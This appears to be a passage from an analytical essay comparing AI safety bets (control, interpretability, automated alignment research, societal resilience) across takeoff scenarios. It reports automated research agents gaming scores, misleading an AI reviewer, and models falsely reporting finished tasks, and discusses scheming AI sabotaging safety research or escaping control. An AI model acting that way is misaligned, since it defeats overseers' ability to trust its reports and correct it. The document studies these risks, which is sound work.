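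In the gradual scenario, the window could last for years. That would give human researchers more time, so a lab would depend less on research by AI it doesn't trust. Control would still help prevent sabotage and produce evidence of it. A lab that caught a model trying to sabotage its work could show concrete evidence to regulators and competitors. A failed attempt under close observation could also alarm the public without hurting anyone, which matters because some people worry that control will prevent the small disasters that would otherwise cause alarm.

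Control is most valuable in the fast-continuous scenario, where a lab may have to use AI for most of its safety research before it has good reason to trust that AI. This period may last only months, but the lab could do a great deal of research in that time. In a sudden jump, restrictions might briefly delay an overwhelmingly capable system, but the lab would have had almost no time to get useful research from a weaker one.

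### Does control target the wrong failures?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth objected in 2025 that control guards against a fairly small part of the danger. He expects most of the catastrophes to come from superintelligence rather than the early systems that control is designed for. The early systems matter, in Wentworth's view, mainly because labs hope to use them to work out how to align the later ones. They could fail at this without any bad intent, by producing research that looks good but is wrong.

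In the failure Wentworth considers most likely, a lab's safety team asks an early AI system how to align a superintelligence, finds nothing wrong with its flawed answer and builds on it. The system might also find clever arguments for ideas the team already liked. Image generators make a similar kind of mistake when they draw baby peacocks with fanned-out tails. Real chicks look nothing like that, but someone who has never seen one wouldn't notice. Similarly, the team can't look at a real superintelligence before deciding whether the plan will work. Control wouldn't prevent this failure, because the system isn't trying to get around any safeguards.

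One reply to Wentworth illustrates the argument with invented figures. Early AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the superintelligence that follows has a 99% chance. The probability of surviving both is 0.90 × 0.01, or 0.9%. If a billion dollars spent on control halves the first risk, the probability rises to 0.95%. If a billion dollars spent on aligning superintelligence cuts the second risk from 99% to 98%, it rises to 1.8%. In this example, spending on alignment adds 18 times as much to the chance of survival, although both would be very good uses of a billion dollars.

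This calculation assumes that control does not reduce the second risk. But a scheming AI system might sabotage the research meant to align its successors, and Shlegeris thinks bad research would be much harder to detect and correct if the system produced it on purpose. If preventing sabotage also raised the chance of surviving superintelligence from 1% to 1.5%, the overall probability would be about 1.4%, and control would add more than half as much as alignment. Wentworth answers that today's models produce a lot of poor research and rarely scheme competently. If both continue at about their present levels, poor research will be a much larger obstacle than scheming.

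Other defenders of control argue that a human-level system would only need to help build a trustworthy successor that was somewhat better than people at safety research. That successor could then take over the work, so the first system wouldn't have to solve the alignment of superintelligence itself. A lab would also find it easier to be cautious if it weren't also dealing with an escaped AI system. Shlegeris accepts much of Wentworth's description of what control leaves out, but doesn't think it justifies giving control less than about 20% of safety research effort.

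That position seems reasonable, though it doesn't address Wentworth's main worry. Control makes it safer to use AI as a researcher, but it doesn't make the research correct. A lab that assumes it does could spend the whole window collecting bad results.

### Interpretability and the time it needs

Interpretability might reveal problems that a model's behaviour doesn't show. Pachocki compares the study of large models to neuroscience, because researchers can find small mechanisms inside them but can't fully describe how the whole system works. Shah and colleagues hoped interpretability would eventually expose misaligned models that had learned to pass their tests, and show whether a model's explanation of an answer matched the reasoning it had used. It could also give human overseers more information. In 2025, they thought the field was too young for any of this and still needed a lot of basic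 science.

Amodei argued the same year that people need this understanding before very powerful models arrive. The order matters because people can still judge a weak model by what it does, but a much stronger one might do things they can't evaluate. Suppose reliable interpretability needs ten more years of research at the present pace, and very powerful models are two years away. Either the research has to go five times as fast or developers have to delay the models. The argument is therefore as much a reason to slow capabilities down, or to automate interpretability research, as to hire more interpretability researchers.

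Anthropic had another reason to accept the risk that its interpretability research would finish late, since a pessimistic case might be hard to tell from an optimistic one. One of the company's researchers said that its first goal in a pessimistic case was to recognise that it was in one, and that it had chosen interpretability partly for that purpose. The researcher called interpretability a high-risk bet that might well not succeed in time. If it succeeded, it could provide compelling evidence that a seemingly safe model was dangerous. That evidence would be much more useful if governments and labs already had a way to stop.

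A gradual takeoff suits this bet best because researchers would have time to do the basic science and test their explanations on many generations of models. In a fast-continuous takeoff, a full understanding would probably come too late unless AI did much of the research, so a lab would have to rely on partial tools. If the jump were sudden, researchers would need to finish before it happened, and their methods would have to work on whatever system made the jump. If that system were built in a fundamentally new way, tools designed for today's language models might be of little use.

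The value of partly understanding a model depends on the decision that understanding has to support. If a lab thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has hidden bad aims, and its tool detects half of such models and never raises a false alarm, then finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 5% (0.05/0.95). That is useful information, but a lab would be foolish to give the model control of its research based on it. Shah and colleagues said in 2025 that they were far from being able to certify a model as safe by understanding its internal workings.

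The same tool is much more useful for monitoring. A monitor makes many small decisions, so it has several chances to catch a model that misbehaves repeatedly. It can also pass doubtful cases to a more accurate system, as OpenAI's detectors already do. Pachocki wants to train monitors that read both a model's written reasoning and its internal activity, which could partly make up for the decline of chain-of-thought monitoring.

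A partial understanding of a model can also be enough to improve its training. In an experiment that Anthropic described in August 2026, Claude tried to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. It adjusted the model's internal activity to steer it away from sycophantic answers, then used the better answers as training examples.

Google DeepMind has also turned to more practical goals for interpretability, which fits its preference for methods that a lab can add to existing training at short notice. This is probably right for a company that may have only a few years before AGI, but it leaves less effort for the deeper understanding that would help most if a model were hiding something. Partial tools may also reassure people too much, because finding one familiar problem in a model does little to show how many unfamiliar ones remain. Researchers can reduce that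 danger by testing their tools on models with deliberately planted problems, although these may be easier to find than real ones.

### Why labs want AI to do safety research

Google DeepMind and OpenAI both plan to use AI for safety research so that safety work can keep pace if capability research accelerates. Pachocki adds that alignment methods have usually come from general progress in AI. Chain-of-thought monitoring, for example, became possible only when models began to reason in writing. On that view, the next important safety methods may depend on the same advances that make alignment harder, and a lab should direct its automated researchers towards finding those methods.

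AI is taking over the running of experiments well before the choice of what to study, and people still do a lot of the work. According to Fortune, OpenAI said in September that more than half of the successful tasks that took its agents four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the work researchers gave the agents. But some internal teams had stopped holding office hours for technical problems because agents now solved many of them.

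### Anthropic's April 2026 experiment

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a test of how far agents could get by themselves on a safety problem called weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to train AI that is more capable than they are. To imitate this, researchers use a weak model to teach a strong one and see how much of the strong model's ability survives the weak teacher's mistakes. They measure the result as the performance gap recovered:

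(student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is the score the strong model gets when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher scored 60% and the best possible score were 80%, a student that recovered 23% of the gap would score 64.6%, and one that recovered 97% would score 79.4%.

Two researchers spent seven days adjusting four promising methods from earlier work and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days. Each had its own workspace, a shared forum for findings and a server that scored its attempts. The agents recovered 97% of the gap over 800 cumulative hours. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

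The agents had far more working time than the two researchers, who would have worked about 112 hours in total at eight hours a day. That advantage is fair, since cheap labour is the main reason to automate research. But people had chosen the problem and the measure of success, and Anthropic says it deliberately picked a problem that was unusually easy to automate. The agents could try an idea, get a score and try again, with no limit on submissions.

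A little human guidance helped the agents. When they all started from the same place, they soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much as the researchers. Giving each agent a different, rather vague starting point worked better. Prescribing a series of steps made the agents do worse, because on their own they ran small trials before committing to large ones.

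*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes the methods the agents found. A fairly simple one recovered 68% of the gap by training the strong model first on the half of the examples about which the teacher was most confident, then on all of them with smaller adjustments. Another used partial interpretability and recovered 93%. It searched the strong model's internal activity for a pattern that seemed to track whether a statement was true, then gave more weight to the teacher's labels when they agreed with that pattern.

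The agents had developed their methods on chat data. When Anthropic applied the methods to new tasks, the best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The coding figure was about twice the human result. The second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding performance worse.

The result also failed to carry over to a production-scale model. When Anthropic tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, the score rose by only half a point, which was not statistically significant. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 78% of the gap in the original setting. The test shows that the 97% result on two small models is a poor guide to what a lab would gain in production, but it doesn't show that such methods can't work at scale. Wen and colleagues tested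 only this one idea, and they suspect that they didn't get a clear enough signal from the larger model.

The agents also tried to score well without solving the problem. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, ignoring the teacher. In coding, an agent ran the programs it was supposed to judge to see which ones worked. Others worked out which model had written each program and used that to guess whether it was correct. Limiting submissions stopped some cheating, but only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries, but only because they understood the task well enough to recognise the tricks.

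### Repairing known failures

A follow-up in August came closer to ordinary safety work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten familiar problems, including deception, sycophancy and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods and testing each one with about half an hour of training on a single chip.

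The agents never saw the test questions, and each method had to improve results on several tests at once. Both rules were meant to make cheating harder. A method's score was the geometric mean of its improvements, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third scored zero, although its ordinary average would be 53%. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

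Anthropic reports that the agents made progress on all ten problems, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. The best methods also helped on tests that the agents hadn't worked on, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. This answers some of the doubts about April's result, although the larger models were still much smaller than a frontier model.

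The study also asked 28 safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the problems. They had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents overtook the best human proposal after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, since the agents could try about 150 methods and keep the best. A team of five agents running for 48 hours costs $960, at about $4 an hour for each agent, excluding the chips used for training. Eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

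In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. A fast-continuous plan depends on this arrangement, in which each model helps make the next one safe. But Claude Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker than the model it was aligning, with scores of 156 and 158 on a general index of capability. It had also optimised for the same audit that produced the 65%, and nobody tested whether the improvement would survive lengthy further training.

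A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In two thirds of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score better by chance. In eight, an agent tried to mislead the AI reviewer that approved each method. Anthropic thinks its monitor caught most of the cheating, because the agents still tended to reveal their intentions in their written reasoning. If later models stop revealing so much there, labs will know less about how honest their automated researchers are.

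These agents could improve quickly because each experiment was short. Chen and colleagues warn that more serious failures may appear only when a model works for days, so each test would also take days. If every trial lasted two days, five agents would need 60 days to test 150 methods, unless the lab gave them many more chips. Capability researchers will often get quicker feedback, so safety could fall behind even if AI were equally good at both kinds of research.

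### Checking work that people can't do themselves

Both experiments had a score to improve. Many of the questions that matter most to a lab, such as whether a new model is safe enough to do the lab's research, have no such score. If AI becomes better than people at safety research, people may find its work as hard to judge as the moves of the best chess programs.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Britain's AI Security Institute, concludes that a lab could become confident that a dangerous model was safe even if the AIs doing its safety research weren't trying to deceive anyone. Safety researchers can't test a model by releasing it where it could do serious harm, so they rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty. Somebody then has to judge what the results imply about the real danger, and people may judge this badly without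 ever finding out.

Human research has the same weakness, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why AI could make it worse. Developers train models to produce work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones people don't notice. Some will be mistakes no human would make. For instance, an agent might choose a file name that lets a model work out that it is being tested. AI will also produce far more work to check. At two hours each, checking the 1,601 methods in the August study would take a researcher about 3,200 hours, well over a year of full-time work.

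Current models already overstate their success when a task is too hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and, in 29% of cases, GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished. People can easily catch this because they know the tasks are impossible, but they wouldn't know that about an unsolved alignment problem.

Even correct papers can add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose a lab starts with a 50% suspicion that a model is scheming, and ten papers each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on one theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers are worthless, the probability falls only to about 5%. Copies of the same model are likely to share assumptions, so a large body of AI-written research may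 contain much less evidence than it seems to.

In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether until experiments failed to find it and a better theory arrived. But a lab that has wrongly approved a dangerous AI system may not get the chance to correct its mistake.

There are two main proposals for making the checking easier. One is to split a hard question into smaller ones that people can judge, as in Google DeepMind's amplified oversight. But some of the smaller questions may also be hard, and existing versions don't handle evidence with shared assumptions well. The other is to train AI on research that people can check and hope that the skill carries over to research they can't. Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision for its April experiment partly because a solution that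 worked generally could help people train AI to research the vaguer problems. But people would find it hard to confirm that the training had worked for the research they can't check, which is where they need it.

Labs can at least measure how good their checking is. Bowkis and colleagues suggest asking agents to hide errors in a body of research and seeing whether reviewers find them. They also propose giving agents research projects that people have finished but the models haven't seen, so the right answer is known. These tests would show how quickly people can check AI's work before they start missing errors. That rate would be more useful for planning than the number of experiments agents can run.

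In the gradual scenario, AI-run research helpfully supplements human research. People have time to repeat important experiments, and later models may reveal earlier mistakes while the stakes are still fairly low. In the fast-continuous scenario, AI-run research is close to indispensable because nothing else is likely to supply enough research in the time available, but people also have the least time to check the results. A lab in that position should probably automate fixes for measurable failures first and save its human researchers for judgements that can't be scored. It also needs to be willing to slow down when unchecked work accumulates.

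If AI capabilities jump suddenly, today's models can help only with safety research done before the jump. They could fix known failures or look for mistakes in a theory, but a system able to solve the alignment of superintelligence might already be too dangerous to use.

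## Societal resilience under each scenario

Control, interpretability and AI-run safety research help a lab keep its own models safe. Societal resilience matters when some lab fails to do this, or when a model does what a criminal asks. Software maintainers, hospitals and governments do most of the resilience work at their own pace, so its value depends heavily on how much time they have.

### From prevention to recovery

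*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) treats harm from AI as a chain of events: somebody uses a system dangerously, the attempt succeeds, and the damage spreads. Society can make harmful use harder, block the harm when somebody tries anyway, limit the damage if the attempt succeeds, and recover afterwards.

In the paper's cyber example, a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to a company's staff to steal secrets. The company can make this harder by keeping staff contact details private. It can block the theft by training staff, flagging suspicious messages and requiring a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files. If the criminal gets in anyway, false documents on the server make the stolen material less useful. Recovery matters more when an attack shuts something down, such as a power grid. It then depends on spare equipment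 and plans for rapid repair.

Companies that make DNA can screen orders so that someone planning a biological attack can't easily get the materials. If somebody releases a virus anyway, disease monitoring and stockpiled protective equipment can keep the first infections from spreading. Antiviral drugs that work against many viruses would limit deaths, and factories that can quickly switch to a new vaccine would help end the outbreak.

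If the measures at each of the four stages halve the expected harm, their benefits multiply and only a sixteenth of the harm remains. Different organisations are responsible for different stages, so a single mistake is less likely to defeat the measures at all four stages than to defeat several safeguards around one model. But the halving is only an assumption, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current resilience efforts as uneven and largely untested.

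### The adaptation window

The first lab to reach a dangerous capability can restrict who uses it. Other developers then catch up, costs fall, and eventually almost anyone can have the same capability. The time in between is the adaptation window. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls it an "adaptation buffer" and argues that governments should use it to prepare, because they can't keep a fixed level of capability scarce forever.

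The window closes because matching an existing model gets cheaper even while the best models get more expensive. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. At that rate, a dangerous capability that cost $1 billion to develop would cost $10 million four years later. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) estimated that the cost of a given level of intelligence had been falling about 40-fold a year, which would make the window much shorter.

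Resilience work protects people from a new capability only to the extent that it is finished before attackers get that capability. Suppose that leaves 18 months, and a government spends the first six agreeing on a programme that takes two years to carry out. The programme will be half done when attackers get the capability. If it replaces vulnerable software in hospitals, half of them will be safer by then, but if it develops a vaccine, it will not yet protect anyone.

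Toner suggests two ways to gain time. Developers can delay the wide release of a dangerous capability, which Toner supports as a temporary measure. They can also predict the capability earlier, so that preparations start before any model has it. Toner thought the window to prepare for AI that helps novices make known pathogens had already opened, because OpenAI's tests suggested that its models were close to doing so. Publishing forecasts costs a lab little, and they are most useful to the organisations that need the longest to prepare.

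### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried to use such a window in April 2026. It gave its Mythos Preview model to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. It had not released the model to the public because nobody had strong enough safeguards against misuse. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports that about 50 partners found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in the first weeks, and that several said they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before.

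Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Far fewer flaws reached each later stage of the process:

| Stage | Serious flaws in open-source projects |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview reports a flaw it rates as serious | 6,202 |
| People check whether the flaw is real | 1,752 |
| They confirm that it is serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic tells the maintainers | about 530, including 175 that nobody had checked first |
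| The maintainers fix it | 75 |

Some of the drop at the end is temporary, because maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public and most of that time remained. But Anthropic also describes a shortage of people. A serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to report flaws more slowly. Anthropic expected its existing findings to include nearly 3,900 serious flaws. At 75 fixes a month, maintainers would need more than four years to get through them.

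The Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported similar results in June, with 97 fixes for 1,596 reported flaws, a count that seems to include less serious ones. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found it odd that almost nothing had been patched. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of flaws that attackers could still use, but until it publishes them, outsiders have to trust its judgement of how serious the flaws are. They have less reason to doubt that repairs were slow, and that slowness reflects badly on the programme.

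Companies fixing their own code worked much faster. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic security tool patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities with a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7. They didn't have to persuade an outside volunteer to accept a report and write the fix. How quickly an institution fixed vulnerabilities therefore depended at least as much on who was responsible for the repair as on how good the model was.

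Criminals were also using AI by then. According to Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026), Google found a criminal group's code for attacking a flaw that defenders didn't know about. The code's textbook style and invented severity score suggested that a language model had helped write it. Google's chief threat analyst said such criminals do best by attacking many targets quickly, because they reveal themselves when they demand money. Defenders who wait a month to install an available patch may therefore be too late.

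### The PHP flaws

In October 2026, the maintainers of PHP had to repair two flaws in software that runs about 70% of websites. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that they had known of one of the flaws since an outside audit in 2024. Nobody then knew how an attacker could use it to take over a server, and every proposed fix risked breaking existing software or causing other problems. The security team, which worked by consensus, couldn't agree and stopped and restarted work for months.

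On 11 August, researchers at the security firm Calif reported both flaws after an AI-assisted review. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) traces the discovery to Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to its restricted cybersecurity models. Two other security firms and OpenAI also found the flaws. Once the maintainers understood the danger, they made the repair their top priority, and they released it on 21 October, 71 days after Calif's report. They arranged for the largest web hosts to get the patch before the public.

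The secrecy nearly held, but rumours appeared on social media two days before the release, and Calif accidentally published a video of its attack working. The security firm Chainguard then shipped the fix to its own customers early, which let attackers study it before everyone else had it. Its chief executive said that reports of attacks justified this. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports don't hold up. However, InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) says Amazon had recorded an attempted attack four days before the patches came out. An embargo may therefore keep a flaw from most attackers but not from the best ones.

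Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the release. InfoQ reports that server administrators spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the fix and how to check that they had installed it. PHP's developers no longer support versions older than 8.2, and Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of all vulnerable systems might not get a patch.

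The feared mass break-ins hadn't happened by 26 October. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports more than 50,000 attack requests against one laboratory's decoy servers and monitoring network. Another researcher recorded 35 successful attacks, but on decoys configured to make the attack easier. One security firm withdrew its statement linking an attack on a European government agency to the PHP2Shell flaws. Another firm says it has an unreleased attack that works reliably against ordinary servers.

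In *PHP had a rough week for security*, Whittaker (2026) attributes the lack of mass attacks to both the coordinated release and luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The lack of mass attacks can't settle that question, because we would expect it whether the preparations worked or the danger was smaller than people thought.

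The events show more clearly what affects the speed of a response. The same organisation spent about two years without agreeing on a fix while the danger was hypothetical, then took ten weeks once somebody had shown that an attack was possible. The big hosts could act in a day because they had prepared, while owners of neglected servers may take years or never act. A better model could find flaws faster, but it wouldn't have shortened most of these delays unless it could also propose a fix that the maintainers trusted and somebody installed.

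### Who pays for resilience

In its November 2025 statement, OpenAI called a "resilience ecosystem" essential whether AI proves to be a normal technology or superintelligence arrives at unprecedented speed. It compared this to cybersecurity, where standards, encryption, monitoring and emergency teams together, rather than any single company or law, reduced the internet's risks enough for people to rely on it. OpenAI wanted national governments to use industrial policy to encourage something similar for AI, but gave no spending figure.

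A few days earlier, OpenAI had said that its nonprofit foundation would commit an initial $25 billion to health and to technical solutions for AI resilience, without saying how much each would receive. That could pay for a great deal of resilience work, but OpenAI's 2023 promise of computing power to its Superalignment team is a good reason to track how much recipients actually get.

Public money had helped to find one of the PHP flaws. The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) says Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency commissioned the 2024 audit. It lasted two months, and the limited budget meant the auditors had to concentrate on the most critical parts of the code. The programme worked as intended, but paying for an audit didn't give PHP the people or decision-making it needed to fix what the auditors found.

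The foundation later called the delay "a structural failure" and asked the companies that depend on PHP to help fund its security (Constantin, 2026, *A structural failure*). Whittaker reports that PHP receives more and more bug reports while the number of contributors stays about the same. Every company that runs PHP benefits from a repair, even if it pays nothing, so each has an incentive to let others pay. This weakens the argument that labs can leave resilience to the market in a gradual scenario. Labs have mostly offered access to their models, which produces more reports, although Anthropic is also working with an open-source security project to help maintainers handle them. A lab that wanted to add the most protection per dollar would probably pay for more maintainers.

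Governments can restrict AI much faster than they can build defences. According to an article in Lawfare, the Trump administration banned worldwide access to Mythos and blocked the release of OpenAI's latest model in the summer of 2026, then lifted both restrictions at the end of June. Such a ban also prevents defenders from using the model. The article argues that the government should use the time before the next such model to hire technical staff, prepare for new kinds of misuse and standardise its tests of open models. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly warn in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that governments that don't invest in resilience will be forced into more onerous and less effective measures.

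### Does defence require stronger models?

Pachocki argues for training much smarter models quickly because defenders will need more than today's AI. Models are becoming superhuman at breaking into and out of computer systems, and Pachocki sees a "narrow window" to secure critical systems with the best models available. Later, people will need powerful, aligned AI to invent new protections and to stop rogue agents in real time, since those agents would act too fast for human guards.

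But those models are also the danger, because each one reveals new ways to attack and other developers will eventually match it. Suppose defenders need six months to repair the flaws that a new model can find. They have one set of flaws to repair at a time if a stronger model arrives every six months, but always two if one arrives every three months, and the second set may be harder. A stronger model helps only if it speeds up repairs by at least as much as it adds to the work. Repair was the slow part in both 2026 cases.

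If one lab stops alone, a less careful competitor may train the stronger model anyway and leave defenders with nothing comparable. Pachocki hopes for voluntary slowdowns and accepts that defence mustn't become an excuse for recklessness. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* goes further and argues that developers who reject restraint have no plan for a world in which survival requires it. It recommends "building the brakes" now, so that people can slow AI development if the evidence becomes strong enough.

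Pachocki's argument therefore supports urgently using the best existing models for defence. It supports training a stronger model only when defenders have a specific need that existing models can't meet, or when a rival is about to reach the same capability. Otherwise, the lab would often do more for defence by helping people use the models it already has.

### What resilience is worth in each scenario

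If change is gradual, resilience is one of the best investments. Society has years to prepare, so software maintainers can work through their backlog, hospitals can replace old software, and governments can build stockpiles and practise for emergencies. Defenders learn from small attacks what works before larger ones arrive. Much of the spending would also be useful if AI progress stalled, since criminals and natural epidemics would still be threats. The main risk is that people treat the extra years as a reason to wait, as PHP's maintainers did.

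In the fast-continuous scenario, resilience is worth less, because firms and governments still have to change procedures and satisfy regulators while models improve. Toner is pessimistic about our chances if several new kinds of misuse, economic disruption and a possible loss of control all arrive within a few years. Work that people start early can still help, such as building vaccine factories and stockpiling protective equipment, which AI can't do in a month but which help against many different pathogens. So can work that AI can do itself, especially writing and testing patches. Somebody still has to install the patches, so defenders should now be turning on automatic updates and retiring machines that nobody maintains.

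A lab that expects this scenario would first pay for slow physical preparations, such as stockpiles, and then for tools that automate repairs as soon as models are good enough. Postponing the stockpiles until AI makes them urgent would be a mistake.

If AGI arrives in a sudden jump, society has almost no time to adapt. Existing preparations would still be in place, but nobody designed them for a system that can outmatch every defence. Such a system could look for the weakest stage in the chain of defences, and by the time people tried to recover, it might control what they needed to do so. Toner explicitly limits the case for adaptation to misuse, because people have long experience of criminals with new tools but no experience of machines more capable than themselves.

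One reply is that better security would slow even that system down. The system may need to escape from a lab, copy itself to other computers, obtain money or order materials, and better security would make each of these harder. But the benefit depends on what the system needs. Greig cites an analysis that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. Securing 99% of them would leave 51,000, which is plenty for a system that only needs somewhere to run. It is much more useful to secure a target that the system can't do without, such as the lab's own computers or the few companies that can make dangerous DNA.

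Even good security would probably only delay an attacking AI system. A two-day delay helps if a monitor has detected the attack and somebody can shut down the data centre, but it helps very little if nobody knows about the attack. For a lab worried about a sudden jump in capabilities, the most useful resilience spending is therefore on protecting a small number of critical targets and on having people with the authority and means to switch the system off.

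## Choosing a mix of safety bets when the scenario is uncertain

A lab that expects a gradual takeoff might still do more good by spending some of its safety budget on less likely scenarios. Other people may already be doing the most work on the most likely scenario, so one more researcher could make a bigger difference in one that is more neglected.

### Where extra effort changes the most

Cotton-Barratt and Ord made this argument in 2014 for the Global Priorities Project, a research group. They expected that in a slow takeoff, concern about AI would spread until safety work had at least as much support as work on climate change. That might mean hundreds of times as much safety work as before. Researchers would also know what kind of system they were dealing with, which could make their work several times more valuable. A fast takeoff would leave no time for either, so work done in advance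 would be a much larger part of the total. They therefore recommended aiming technical research at fast takeoff.

Their advice on strategy was different. They wanted people to push the world towards a slow takeoff whenever possible, because it would get much more safety work. Someone who assumed a fast takeoff would overlook that option. They also worried that warnings about recursive self-improvement could encourage developers to try it.

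In 2022, Shlegeris also argued that takeoff speed determines who works on alignment. If takeoff is slow, alignment problems show up in AI systems that are already commercially important, so industry works on them. If it is fast, the danger doesn't become much more obvious beforehand, and people who already worry about catastrophe have to do most of the research. A safety researcher who expects a slow takeoff should therefore predict which problems companies will neglect and work on those. For example, Shlegeris thought companies would obviously use their current models to help evaluate new ones, whether or not safety researchers proposed it, but was less sure they would push such methods as far as possible.

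Two replies to Shlegeris suggest that a slow takeoff needs more early safety work than this implies. One is that companies fix the problems their customers notice, and may train a model to look good while leaving the other problems in place. The other is that some research takes years no matter how many people work on it. If takeoff lasts ten years and the research takes eleven, research that starts when takeoff begins will finish too late, however many people join.

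Forethought compares early and late dates for AGI instead of fast and slow takeoffs, though it expects a later AGI to bring a slower takeoff. People often say that early dates deserve priority because they are more neglected and more dangerous. Forethought replies that a later date gives people time to build up money, staff and knowledge. It estimates that the effective altruism community, which has supplied much of the field's money and staff, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, the community would be two to six times as large after eight years.

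Preventing an AI takeover also does more good if the world that survives is a better one. Two Forethought researchers separately estimated how good the future would be if AI didn't take over. Their estimates were 29% and 54% higher if AI research became fully automated by 2035 than if it did so by 2027, mainly because a rushed transition makes it easier for a handful of people to seize power. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the later case would therefore do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the earlier one. The researchers admit they could easily have reached the opposite ranking on a different day.

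Forethought concludes that which AGI arrival dates people should plan for depends on what they can contribute. Those who already know the field and can start immediately should probably concentrate on the earlier dates. Funders should look further ahead, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. A frontier lab's safety researchers belong to the first group, while a foundation with a large endowment, such as OpenAI's, is closer to the second.

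### A simple model

Suppose that failure would be equally bad in every scenario and that nobody knows how much safety work success requires. If each doubling of total effort is equally likely to be the one that solves the problem, the chance of success grows with the logarithm of effort. One more unit of work then adds a benefit proportional to 1/*N*, where *N* is the effort that others supply. The value of a unit spent on a particular bet is

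value = sum over scenarios of *p* × *k* / *N*

where *p* is the probability of the scenario and *k* is the chance that today's work applies there.

Suppose the gradual scenario has a probability of 0.7 and receives 1,000 units of effort from others, while the fast one has a probability of 0.3 and receives 100 units. If today's work is certain to apply in both, the gradual scenario contributes 0.7/1,000, or 0.0007, and the fast one 0.3/100, or 0.003. The fast scenario contributes about 4.3 times as much, although it is less than half as likely. The order reverses if *k*, the chance that today's work applies, is less than about 23% as high in the fast scenario as in the gradual one (0.0007/0.003).

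Different bets can fall on different sides of that threshold. Suppose work on control has an 80% chance of applying in the gradual scenario and a 30% chance in the fast one. The second chance is 38% of the first, which is above the threshold, so control still gets most of its value from the fast scenario. If a programme to understand models completely has chances of 60% and 5%, the ratio is only 8%, and the programme gets most of its value from the gradual scenario. These chances are invented, but a lab could ask its researchers for estimates.

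The model also shows why the field needs a mix even if a single lab doesn't. Suppose each project a funder can support is useful in only one scenario and is sure to apply there. The first 329 units should all go to the fast scenario, bringing its total to 429. After that, the two scenarios offer equal returns, and the funder should divide new money seven to three in favour of the gradual one. Very few labs could supply 329 units when everyone else supplies 100, so a lab's best choice may be to spend much more on one scenario than the other.

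### Which assumptions carry the result

The tenfold difference in outside effort matters most. If nine tenths of industry's work in the gradual scenario only hides problems, the useful effort is 100 units in both scenarios, and the gradual scenario contributes 2.3 times as much as the fast one. But Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought the difference might be a factor of hundreds. If useful effort differed a hundredfold, the fast scenario would contribute 43 times as much as the gradual one.

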